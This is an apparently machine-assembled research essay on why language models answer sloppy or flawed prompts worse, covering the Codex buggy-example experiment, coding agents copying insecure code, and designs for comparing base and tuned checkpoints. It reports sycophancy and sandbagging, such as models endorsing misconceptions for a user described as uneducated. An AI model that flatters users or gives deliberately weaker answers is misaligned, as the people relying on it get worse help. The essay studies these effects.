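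*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) measured both correctness and sycophancy in models' responses to coding requests written in five tones. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Neutral requests got the highest average correctness score, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised measured sycophancy by 82.5%.

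The 9.0% drop is relative to the neutral score, so sarcasm lowered the score by about half a point out of ten. Threats lowered it by 1.5%, or less than a tenth of a point, and polite requests lowered it by 4.7%. The abstract doesn't include the sample size or scoring method, so we can't tell whether half a point is more than chance. The 82.5% increase is also hard to interpret without the starting level, because it could mean a rise from 2% to 3.65% of replies or from 40% to 73%.

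Even if both changes are real, they don't show that sycophancy made the code worse. People being sarcastic often say the opposite of what they mean, so sarcasm could make a request harder to understand and, separately, prompt an apology. If one judge gave both scores, a grovelling tone might also have lowered the correctness score.

Averages alone can't show whether an increase in sycophancy explains a drop in accuracy. Suppose sarcasm raises the share of sycophantic replies from 20% to 40% and lowers the share of correct ones from 60% to 54%. If sycophantic replies are correct 36% of the time and others 66%, whatever the user's tone, the increase in sycophancy accounts for the whole loss. But the averages would be the same if both kinds of reply were correct 60% of the time with neutral requests and 54% with sarcastic ones, and then sycophancy would account for none of the loss.

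Looking at individual replies would help but wouldn't be enough, because a difficult task could make a model both more apologetic and more likely to fail. Such associations can be misleading. For example, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that, across 777,453 real conversations from 2023, users were more likely to be hostile just after the assistant apologised, yet models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. The first pattern could arise because apologies often follow mistakes, and the second because better-tuned models both apologise more and annoy people less.

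The same conversations show why researchers can't measure the effect of hostility by comparing the replies that polite and hostile users happen to get. The rate of harassment in users' opening messages, before the model had replied, ranged from 0.2% to 7% across models. Different models attracted different people, who probably also asked for different things.

A better test would change the sycophancy directly, by sending the same neutral and sarcastic coding requests with and without an instruction to leave out apologies and praise. If the instruction improved correctness mainly for the sarcastic requests, sycophancy would be a plausible cause of the drop in correctness. If it removed the apologies but the code stayed just as bad, something else would probably be the cause.

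## Testing a text predictor with flawed examples

The studies of typos and insults almost exclusively tested models trained as assistants, so sycophancy could have caused any worse answers. Sycophancy is a much less likely cause in a model that has only learned to predict text. The clearest early test of such a model used computer code, which researchers can run to see whether it works.

### The Codex experiment

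*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, the forerunner of the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The team further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. This training was still next-token prediction, with no instruction tuning or preference training, so Codex counts as a base model here.

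They also wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, then a docstring, a note in plain English describing what the function should do. The model writes the function, and a program tests it. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on its first try.

For the experiment on flawed examples, the researchers used 158 of the problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. One function is supposed to list the planets that orbit between two given planets. The wrong version works when the planet nearer the sun is named first, but returns an empty list when the order is reversed. Another function is supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but the wrong version sorts the letters of the whole sentence.

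Each test prompt contained three solved problems followed by the task, which was never one of the three. The solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong. A control prompt contained only the task. The researchers ran models of several sizes at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the output close to the most probable tokens.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger in larger models. In another version, a comment before the task told the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little. The paper shows the scores in a graph, without exact figures.

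Neither sycophancy nor lost information explains this well. The prompt contained no opinion to agree with, and the task was worded identically each time.

Codex also did worse on the control prompt, which had no examples, than it did with correct examples, so part of the gap between correct and buggy examples comes from the correct ones helping. For example, if a model solved 30% of the tasks after correct examples, 25% after none and 20% after buggy ones, the bugs would account for only half of the ten-point gap.

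### Misaligned or just incompetent?

Chen and colleagues treated the result as a case of misalignment and proposed a test for it. When a model produces one output and the user would prefer another, the model is misaligned if it can produce the preferred output and can also tell when the user wants that output and when the user wants the other. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is incompetent rather than misaligned.

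The evidence for the first condition is good, since the same models wrote better code for the same tasks when shown correct examples. For the second, the researchers assumed without testing that it would be easy to fine-tune Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code.

Anyone who suspects quality matching needs to show that the model can give the right answer. But even if the model can do this and recognises that the user wants the truth, quality matching may not be the cause of its mistake. A sycophantic model that repeats a user's mistake may also meet both conditions.

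The researchers also considered whether the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that their unfamiliarity alone made the model perform worse. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A file of neat textbook exercises that are all slightly wrong is probably rare, even if each bug is common. A good check would be to test the model with correct examples that are just as unusual.

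Rohin Shah and a commenter disagreed about whether to call this behaviour "misalignment". In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah praised the experiment for showing a model that would "know" how to do what people want without being "motivated" to do it. The commenter objected that a simulator-like model is meant to find the most probable continuation, so continuing buggy code with more bugs is intended behaviour. Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, whatever its training was for. An agent that exploits a badly specified reward is also doing what its training rewarded, and people call that misalignment. He added that he wasn't ascribing goals to Codex, since a model can lack a motive to help without having some other motive.

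The commenter eventually accepted the word. Both of them had expected Codex to continue buggy code with buggy code, so their dispute has little bearing on why the code got worse.

### Why a growing gap is hard to interpret

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger Codex models wrote better code than smaller ones even when the prompt contained bugs. Performance improved faster with size when the prompt was clean.

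They classify the result as "unwanted imitation", in which a model learns a pattern that helps it predict its training data but that users don't want. The simulator account suggests that better predictors imitate bad writing more faithfully. If so, the gap should grow with model size.

The growing gap doesn't by itself show that larger models imitate more, though. Suppose buggy examples make every model lose one fifth of its correct solutions. A small model that solves 10% of the tasks after clean examples would drop to 8%, and a large one that solves 30% would drop to 24%. The gap would triple from two points to six, even though both models are equally susceptible. Showing greater imitation would require a larger proportional loss, such as the large model dropping to 18%.

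The trend might also not continue. McKenzie and colleagues found it hard to predict what happens to unwanted imitation in still larger models.

### Matching quality or copying a pattern

Even if buggy examples do cause bugs, the model might just be copying them, without inferring anything about how competent the writer is.

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated function before each HumanEval problem. The function had a docstring but only one line of code, such as "pass", which does nothing. A later Codex model's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and 62% to 93% of its answers contained that line. An unfinished function isn't necessarily the work of a bad programmer, so this looks much more like copying than quality matching.

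They also tested anchoring, the human tendency to stay too close to a starting value. The function they added to the prompt began like a correct solution to the task but then went wrong by printing every input in a loop. Accuracy fell again. When the prompt also supplied at least the first line of the correct solution, Codex reproduced the start of the loop in 32% to 61% of its answers. Some of those answers were still correct, so the model was combining the flawed code with a real attempt at the task.

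The original Codex experiment is less open to this objection because its examples solved different problems and had different bugs, but a model could still infer the wrong task from them. McKenzie and colleagues describe a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model sees ten worked examples of judging whether someone was right to take a bet. The answers are all correct, but the good bets all happen to win and the bad ones all lose. When the final question described a bad bet that won, several families of large models did worse than chance. Because the examples contained no mistakes, the models can't have been matching their quality. They had apparently learned to judge bets by their results. Similarly, Codex could have learned from three buggy solutions that the task was to write functions that nearly work.

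Two studies of real bugs are often cited on this question, but neither deliberately made the code in the prompt worse. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to lines that had once contained a bug. On average, the models completed about 151 lines correctly and 149 with a bug, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones, which the models may simply have memorised.

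Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used a similar design with 16,899 one-line bugs and found that Codex and similar models reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. Adding automatically generated comments to the prompt made most models less likely to reproduce the bugs. For Codex, even comments generated from the buggy code lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes, and the researchers suggest that just attempting to comment the code helps. Quality matching would explain this, since careful programmers write more comments, but the comments could also help by describing what the code is for, which they can do even when the code is slightly wrong.

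### How large is the effect now?

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment. It tested coding agents, which are tuned models that can explore and edit a whole project. The agents got identical tasks in projects where the existing code was either secure or contained security flaws.

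In the first set of 96 tasks, the agent had to write a new web application next to several finished ones that it didn't need. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of applications that were both correct and secure, compared with having no neighbouring applications.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 |
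| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 |

So the average gap between good and bad context was 7.8 points, but less than half of it was damage from the bad context.

The second set consisted of 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code while similar code elsewhere was either secure or insecure. The effect was far larger in this set. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. There was no neutral version, so these figures also combine the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. The effect may have been larger because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task.

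These results show that current models still write worse code when the surrounding code is worse, but they fit copying better than quality matching. When the neighbouring applications had kinds of flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the new application's security changed only slightly. A model that took the flaws as a sign of a careless programmer should have become more careless in general. The agents also described copying when asked why they had written the vulnerable code, saying in 76.5% of cases that they were following code elsewhere in the project. These explanations may not be accurate, but programmers usually do want an assistant to follow a project's conventions.

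Warnings have mixed results. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs, Claude Opus 5 did as well with insecure neighbouring code as with none. GLM 5.3 partly improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve. Secure neighbouring code also helped less with this warning than with an instruction to follow the project's style.

Other recent experiments put a wrong answer to the same question in the prompt, which makes copying even easier. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro programming problems that each model had failed on its first try. Accuracy fell by 36% on average when the conversation contained five wrong answers from the assistant, and by 45% when the user suggested a wrong solution. In a separate test, seven smaller models answered science questions after seeing the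 same wrong option ten times. Between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers were that option, compared with about a third expected from random mistakes.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one wrong draft in the prompt lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 89% to 81% on questions about what a piece of code does. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested only on contest mathematics, lost at most about six points with one wrong draft. Open models still lost a lot of accuracy on most of the tasks when they were told outright that the draft was wrong.

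The best recent evidence that flawed examples have an effect beyond being copied comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, adding a new number each time. They then rewrote the model's earlier replies to contain a chosen proportion of errors. In histories of the same length, the model got the next addition wrong more often when more of its earlier replies contained errors. Each addition was scored from the total just before it, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one.

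There was no earlier answer to copy, so the result is hard to explain unless the model was continuing a record of poor work. Larger models, including some with more than 200 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the context, or that the models did not use their earlier answers when reasoning about the new one. If this result holds more widely, quality matching could be much weaker in the reasoning models that many people now use.

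### A careless request is different

The flawed text in the Codex experiment was finished work of the same kind the model was about to write. The misspelled ibuprofen question is a careless request written by someone other than the person answering, so it is weaker evidence about how good the answer will be.

The apparent source of the flawed text does seem to matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models as part of their own output or as somebody else's. On school mathematics problems, the models produced nearly three times as many words that signal a correction when the error was somebody else's. A chat model may therefore be quicker to notice a mistake in the user's message than to depart from its own earlier mistake. Nam and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the user in their experiment endorsed the wrong solution, which may have prompted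 sycophancy.

### Repeating the test

Chen and colleagues published their prompts, so the original experiment is easy to rerun. But HumanEval has been online since 2021, so current models have probably seen many of its solutions. A new test needs fresh problems that the model solves about half the time. Researchers should choose these problems using runs separate from the test itself, because a problem that the model failed once by bad luck will look easier on the next try, whatever the prompt contains.

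Each problem should then appear in all the versions below. The baseline is the clean request alone unless the table lists a different one.

| Before the task | Request | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct solutions | Clean | Distraction by the extra text |
| Three solutions with subtle bugs | Clean | Quality matching or copying |
| Three solutions with a bug that can't occur in the task | Clean | Quality matching, since there is nothing to copy |
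| Three correct solutions in an odd but tidy style | Clean | Fragility |
| Nothing | Misspelled | Quality matching, lost information or fragility |
| Three correct solutions | Misspelled | If the loss is smaller than without the solutions, evidence of a competent writer offsets the misspellings |

Several HumanEval docstrings already contain typos, such as "closerst" and "fallls", so anyone reusing them should fix these in the clean version before making a misspelled one. The misspelled version should keep the function's name, its inputs and any sample results intact, so that the request still determines the answer.

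Where the misspellings appear also matters. In a code file, the same person usually writes the docstring and the function, so a misspelled docstring is direct evidence about whoever writes the answer. To test a careless request from someone else, researchers could put a misspelled message from a colleague above a tidy code file. With a chat model, the request would go in the user's turn. If the misspelled docstring lowers the score but the misspelled message doesn't, the model may be matching one writer's quality without carrying it over to another. Quality matching would then explain little about bad answers to sloppy chat prompts.

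*A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which tests how surrounding code affects security, separates code that can't be built, code that fails its functional tests, code that works but can be attacked, and code that is secure. For each task, it subtracts the success rate with only the target file from the rate with added context. A general test could use similar scoring to separate code that doesn't run from code that runs but gives wrong results. Quality matching mainly predicts more of the second kind, especially after subtle bugs.

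A small drop in accuracy is hard to detect without many problems. Suppose 15% of the problems switch between solved and unsolved when the context changes, and the model attempts each problem once in each context. With 158 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so a drop of 3.4 points, the average that Sun and colleagues found with insecure neighbours, could easily be chance. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and a 3.4-point drop would be fairly clear.

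## Comparing a base model with its tuned versions

No published study appears to have tested sloppy prompts on the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints of one model. To find out which stage of training makes a model answer sloppy prompts badly, researchers would have to send the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after each stage. In the Codex experiment, a text predictor wrote worse code after buggy examples, but the experiment didn't include a tuned version of the model. Nostalgebraist compared base and tuned models, but measured how often they agreed with users, not how good their answers were.

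The closest comparison is in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, which tested nine base models and their tuned versions. Typos lowered the base models' accuracy too, so some of the damage exists before any tuning. This could happen because the models match the quality of the text, but it could also happen because typos remove information, especially when 40% or 70% of the words contain them.

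*LANTERN* found that tuned models handled altered open-ended prompts better than base models did. But those alterations changed what the prompt asked for, such as four answers instead of two, so this result doesn't measure the effect of sloppy writing. The typos were in the paper's multiple-choice questions.

### How to run the comparison

The main obstacle is finding suitable checkpoints. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a phrase that chatbots overuse in Chinese, used five model families that had both a base and an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Of these, only Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 also had a checkpoint from the end of preference training. One has since become available for OLMo 3.

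Each question needs a clean version and a sloppy version with the same meaning. Every checkpoint should first get both versions in the same plain-text format, such as "Question: Is it safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets? Answer:". The tuned checkpoints should then get the same questions in their normal chat format, because that is how people use them.

A base model and its tuned versions are best compared by how much each one's score drops from clean to sloppy prompts. Raw scores can mislead because the gap between models can depend heavily on how they are tested. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, where they counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by 32.7 points with no worked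 examples in the prompt, but by only 3.9 points with eight. On another mathematics test, base Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by either 10.8 points or 0.8, depending on which program graded the answers. Measuring the drop within each checkpoint avoids much of this problem because the clean and sloppy prompts use the same examples and grader.

Drops in accuracy are still hard to compare when the base and tuned models start from different scores. Suppose sloppy writing lowers a base model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and its tuned version's from 90% to 85%. The tuned version's drop is half as large in percentage points but slightly larger in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), at 0.46 compared with 0.41. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before they see the results.

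Comparing two drops also takes more questions than measuring one. In the earlier example with 1,000 problems, one drop had a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If two drops vary independently, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so an increase from two points to four could easily be chance.

### What the timing of a drop suggests

| When the drop appears | Most direct reading | Other possible causes |
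|---|---|---|
| Already in the base model | Quality matching | Lost information, or habits learned from chatbot text in pretraining |
| After instruction tuning | Fragility | Sycophancy or reader adaptation copied from the tuning examples, or a base model that scored too low to show a drop |
| Only after preference training | Sycophancy, if raters accept weaker answers to careless questions | Other habits of the models that wrote the preferred responses |
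| In the base model, then shrinking | Tuning suppresses quality matching | Tuned scores too high to show the drop |

If a base model answers sloppy prompts worse, that doesn't by itself show that it is matching the quality of the text, because the errors may have removed information it needed. To rule this out, the next test should place a misspelled paragraph before a clean question.

OLMo 3 also has a version that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning in between. If the drop were smaller in that version than in the base model, the examples of good assistant replies used in instruction tuning couldn't be the reason. A smaller drop would fit the suggestion by Sinha and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to continue a record of poor work.

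### Damage from tuning that isn't sycophancy

The comma bans described earlier show that tuning can make answers worse even when the model isn't flattering or agreeing with the user. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave 40 questions to base and tuned versions of three models, with and without each of eight restrictions on wording. A judge model saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how comprehensive each was. The table shows how much the restrictions changed the ratings.

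| Model | All restrictions, base | All restrictions, tuned | Ban on "the", base | Ban on "the", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% | −23% | −24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48% | +5% | −51% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% | −24% | −20% |

The contrast between base and tuned versions is large for Qwen but much weaker for Mistral. Banning "the" hurt the base versions of Llama and Mistral about as much as the tuned ones, though the tuned versions' losses were more consistent. The judge preferred the unrestricted answer to the one without "the" in 65% of comparisons for base Llama and 98% for tuned Llama.

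The test may also have favoured the base models. Their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. A base model's score also wouldn't fall if the model ignored a ban, and the paper gives compliance rates only for tuned models.

The tuned models could write fuller answers under the same restrictions. Asked to explain vaccines without using "the", Qwen wrote 55 words instead of its usual 402. When it answered freely and then rewrote the answer without "the", it produced 323. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches a small set of templates for good answers, and that a model gives a minimal reply when a restriction disrupts them. Even telling Qwen to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

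Typos may not have the same effect as a comma ban, because a ban is an instruction about the reply and a typo is an accident in the question. The study also tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

Researchers could check whether typos disrupt the same templates by starting the reply to a misspelled question with the opener that the clean question gets. If the rest of the answer recovers, the typos had probably disrupted the template. The opener should be an empty phrase like "Certainly!", because a knowledgeable first sentence would also suggest a competent writer, so quality matching could explain the recovery too.

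In the study, Llama's average loss was 3.5% when the judge rated its answers one at a time and 23.4% when the judge saw them in pairs. Zhou and colleagues had their judge rate replies individually, so they may have underestimated the effect of clumsy prompts.

Tuned models can be less fragile than base models in some respects. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocked some of the tokens that models preferred while they solved GSM8K problems. With the mildest blocking, the base version of OLMo 2 7B still solved 15% of the problems it had previously got right, and the tuned version solved 45%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 25% to 90% with tuning. But tuning made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B, or on trivia questions.

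*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive to rewording that kept the prompt's meaning. The effect depended on how much weight training gave to predicting the prompt and the response. Two developers could therefore tune the same base model on the same examples and get models that differ in how sensitive they are to rewording.

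### Following a change from stage to stage

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared checkpoints from every stage, though on a task without sloppy prompts. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Many gave the same answer for nearly every text, so Laubrock used their probabilities to measure how strongly they leaned towards "AI". He then calculated d′, which measures how well these leanings separate AI texts from human ones. A d′ of zero is no better than guessing, and a negative value means that the model tends to lean more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI ones.

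The table gives the results for OLMo 2 on textbook summaries. The last column converts d′ into the chance that the model leans more towards "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | d′ | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.12 | 47% |
| After instruction tuning | −0.50 | 36% |
| After preference training | −0.46 | 37% |
| After final reinforcement learning | −0.44 | 38% |

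The whole decline happened during instruction tuning, so preference training is not a plausible cause. Apertus, an open Swiss model, followed the same pattern on these summaries, falling from 0.43 to −0.04 and then staying level. But in the conversational version of OLMo 3, judgments of short chat messages got clearly worse only during preference training. A researcher who tested only one model on one kind of text could easily be wrong about which stage causes the decline in general.

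The OLMo 2 results also show why the prompts must be identical. The finished model had a d′ of −0.16 in its normal chat format, and the base model had a d′ of −0.12 in plain text. Comparing these two values would suggest that tuning had changed almost nothing.

The results also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Laubrock compared base and tuned models in 18 combinations of model and text type. With the original prompt, d′ fell in 14 of them, but it fell with all three versions of the prompt in only eight. A test of sloppy prompts should therefore use several phrasings of each question.

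These judgments show that instruction tuning can make a model use information worse even when there is no one to please. They don't measure answer quality or the effect of careless writing.

Instruction tuning can also help a model use information it already has. Laubrock tested whether models could recognise true statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Base OLMo 2 ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time, and instruction tuning raised this to 99%. A simple classifier that read the base model's activations already separated true from false perfectly, so the information was present before tuning, but the base model's answers made little use of it.

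The same technique could help with misspelled questions. If a classifier can still find the right answer in the activations but the model gives a wrong one, lost information is an unlikely explanation.

The tuning data may explain why the model got better at judging whether statements are true but worse at judging who wrote a text. Laubrock found 2,685 requests for the first kind of judgment in OLMo 2's instruction data and none for the second. He then fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. Adding these judgments raised d′ on newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the official model's decline, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

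A similar experiment would test the causes of bad answers to sloppy prompts more directly than comparing published checkpoints does. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of a base model on the same ordinary conversations. The first copy would also train on 2,000 misspelled questions with thorough answers, the second on the same questions with thin answers, and the third on tidy questions with thorough answers. If new misspellings harmed the first copy's answers least, developers would have a fairly easy fix.

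### When the base model doesn't answer

A base model that continues a question with more questions scores close to zero on both clean and sloppy prompts, so any drop from one to the other would be hard to detect. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that the base version of Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version.

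The base model had more ability than this suggests. When Hewitt and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 good responses without the instructions that had prompted them, it won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Even with no extra training, the base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80% of the time. The instruction-tuned model did so 77% of the time. Much of the effect of instruction tuning is therefore to make assistant-like responses more probable, because the base model has already learned which responses belong to which questions.

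Researchers can therefore test a base model without having it write an answer. They could prepare a thorough answer and a thin answer to the ibuprofen question, both in tidy prose, and calculate the probability of each after the clean and sloppy versions:

Shift = [log P(thorough | clean) − log P(thin | clean)] − [log P(thorough | sloppy) − log P(thin | sloppy)]

A positive shift means the sloppy writing moved the model towards the thin answer. A general bias against long answers cancels out because the same two answers appear on both sides of the subtraction.

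A more common solution is to put worked examples in the prompt. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave base models three examples because the models' answers were unstable without them. Models also copy the formatting of examples, so the paper tested examples with and without lists and bold text. In a test of sloppy prompts, three tidy, competent answers could cancel the effect of a misspelled question by raising the quality of the context, so researchers should compare tidy examples with sloppy ones.

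Tidy examples in the prompt don't seem to protect tuned models from typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* varied the number of examples from zero to five and found that typos reduced accuracy by almost the same amount each time. This is mild evidence against quality matching in those models, since several competent answers in the prompt should have offset some of the typos' effect.

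Training on responses alone, as Hewitt and colleagues did, would also test whether tidy questions in the tuning data make a model fragile. One copy of the base model would be tuned only on responses, and another on the same responses paired with tidy questions. If misspellings harm the first copy less, the tidy questions probably made the second more fragile.

### When the base model has already seen chatbots

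Some recent base models, such as Qwen2.5, learned from assistant text before any official tuning. Hewitt and colleagues note that including instruction data in pretraining is becoming common. Ordinary web pages now also contain a lot of chatbot writing.

This makes the first row of the table on timing less reliable. If a recent base model answers sloppy prompts worse, it could have learned sycophancy or fragility from chatbot text. If it doesn't, it may have already learned that assistants answer sloppy questions well. Yet assistant text in pretraining doesn't seem to produce every fault of a tuned model. The wording restrictions harmed the base version of Qwen2.5 least.

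Hewitt and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using a version of OLMo from February 2024, whose developers had not deliberately added instruction data. But that model is weak, so low scores are a bigger concern. Researchers could test both an old and a recent base model. They could also search published pretraining data for chat transcripts, much as Laubrock searched the tuning data.

### When tuning hides quality matching

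If a drop disappears after tuning, the model may have stopped matching quality, or the effect may have become harder to see. Yao and colleagues found a wider gap between answers in tuned models, which could hide the effect. Laubrock likewise found that log-odds varied far more between texts after tuning. The shift in probabilities defined above can detect an effect too weak to change the answer. Researchers should also report this shift relative to each checkpoint's usual variation, because the same shift means less in a model whose log-odds are more extreme.

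Easy questions can also hide the effect of typos. A model that gets nearly all of them right may keep doing so after a few typos, even if the typos lower its confidence. The questions should therefore vary in difficulty, so that each checkpoint gets some wrong even without typos.

Two changes can also cancel each other out. Suppose quality matching lowers a base model's score on sloppy prompts by six points. Instruction tuning might halve that loss but add a three-point loss from fragility. The total drop would still be six points, although half of it would now have a different cause. To detect this, researchers would need to check at each stage whether the mistakes are the kind that careless writers make.

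Comparing a tuned model's results in chat format and plain text may show whether the tendency to match quality is gone. If misspellings lower scores only slightly in the chat format but a lot in plain text, the model may still match quality whenever the chat markers are missing. Fragility could produce the same result, since plain text is unusual for a tuned model, but it should then also lower scores on clean plain-text questions.

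## Separating the writing from the person who wrote it

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model began to answer sloppy prompts badly, but not what in the prompts it is responding to. The misspelled ibuprofen question signals both that the text is careless and that its writer may know little about medicine.

If the thin answer first appears after preference training, raters may have taught the model that weaker answers are good enough for people who can't check them, or to keep things simple for beginners. In *ExPerT* (2026), people were more satisfied with answers fitted to their level of expertise, so preference training could easily reward adapting to the reader as well as sycophancy.

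A drop in the base model's answer quality on sloppy prompts is also ambiguous. The model may be matching the careless text, or it may have inferred that a beginner is asking and predicted the simple explanation that beginners usually get. A stronger test varies the quality of the writing and the writer's apparent expertise separately.

### The crossed design

The researcher writes a clean and a sloppy version of each question, then pairs each version with a description of an expert user, a description of a novice user, or no description. For the ibuprofen question, the description could be "The user is a hospital pharmacist" or "The user left school at 15 and has no medical training."

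The description should go in a clean note before the conversation, so that it doesn't change how careless the user's message looks. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used notes of this kind, formatted like the memory that some chatbots keep about their users.

Two more prompts complete the test. In the first, the pharmacist writes in clean prose, "A customer handed me this note. Please answer it for my own reference," and then copies out the misspelled question. The prompt includes "for my own reference" because an answer meant for the customer could reasonably be simpler. In the second, the pharmacist writes clean prose but makes a factual mistake, such as "I believe ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure."

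The table gives each explanation's prediction of answer quality, compared with the answer to a clean question from the expert. The sycophancy column assumes that raters accept weaker answers when the user seems unable to check them.

| Prompt | Quality matching | Sycophancy | Reader adaptation | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question, novice | Small loss at most | Loss | Simpler wording, perhaps less detail | No loss |
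| Sloppy question, expert | Loss | Little or no loss | Little or no change | Loss |
| Sloppy question, novice | Loss, perhaps slightly larger than for the expert | About the same loss as for a clean question from a novice | About the same change as for a clean question from a novice | Same loss as for the expert |
| Sloppy question from a third party, expert user | Loss | Little or no loss | Little or no change | Same loss as for the expert's own sloppy question |
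| Clean question with a wrong belief, expert | Small loss at most | Agreement with the belief | Correction of the belief | No loss |

Under quality matching, a clean question from a novice could still get a slightly worse answer, because the description of the user is also part of the text. On the web, the best medical answers may not appear on pages where somebody says they know nothing about medicine. The rows with an expert user and a sloppy question are therefore more informative. Quality matching and lost information both predict worse answers there, so a researcher who finds them still needs the earlier test for lost information.

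Researchers should score every answer against the same list of facts. For the ibuprofen question, these are the rise in blood pressure, the weaker effect of the blood pressure tablets and the risk to the kidneys. Advice to ask a pharmacist shouldn't count, because it doesn't help a user who is one.

The researcher should also check that the model treats the description as true, because a self-declared pharmacist who writes "ibuprofin" might not be convincing. One way to check is to ask the model in a separate conversation how much the user probably knows. The researcher can also use several wordings of each description in case one is odd.

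### Changing the description but not the question

Several studies have tested the top row of the table, or something close to it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA. They reported that models endorsed more misconceptions for the uneducated user, and called this sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the 2022 study used only one dataset, tested no publicly available models and reported no score without a biography. Without that score, nobody can tell whether the models did worse than usual for the uneducated user or better than usual for the educated one.

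Poole-Dayan and colleagues included that baseline. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and ran each test four times. Their strictest comparison used two pairs of biographies, one describing an American and the other an Iranian. Within each pair, the biographies described the same interests in similar language but differed in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

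| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
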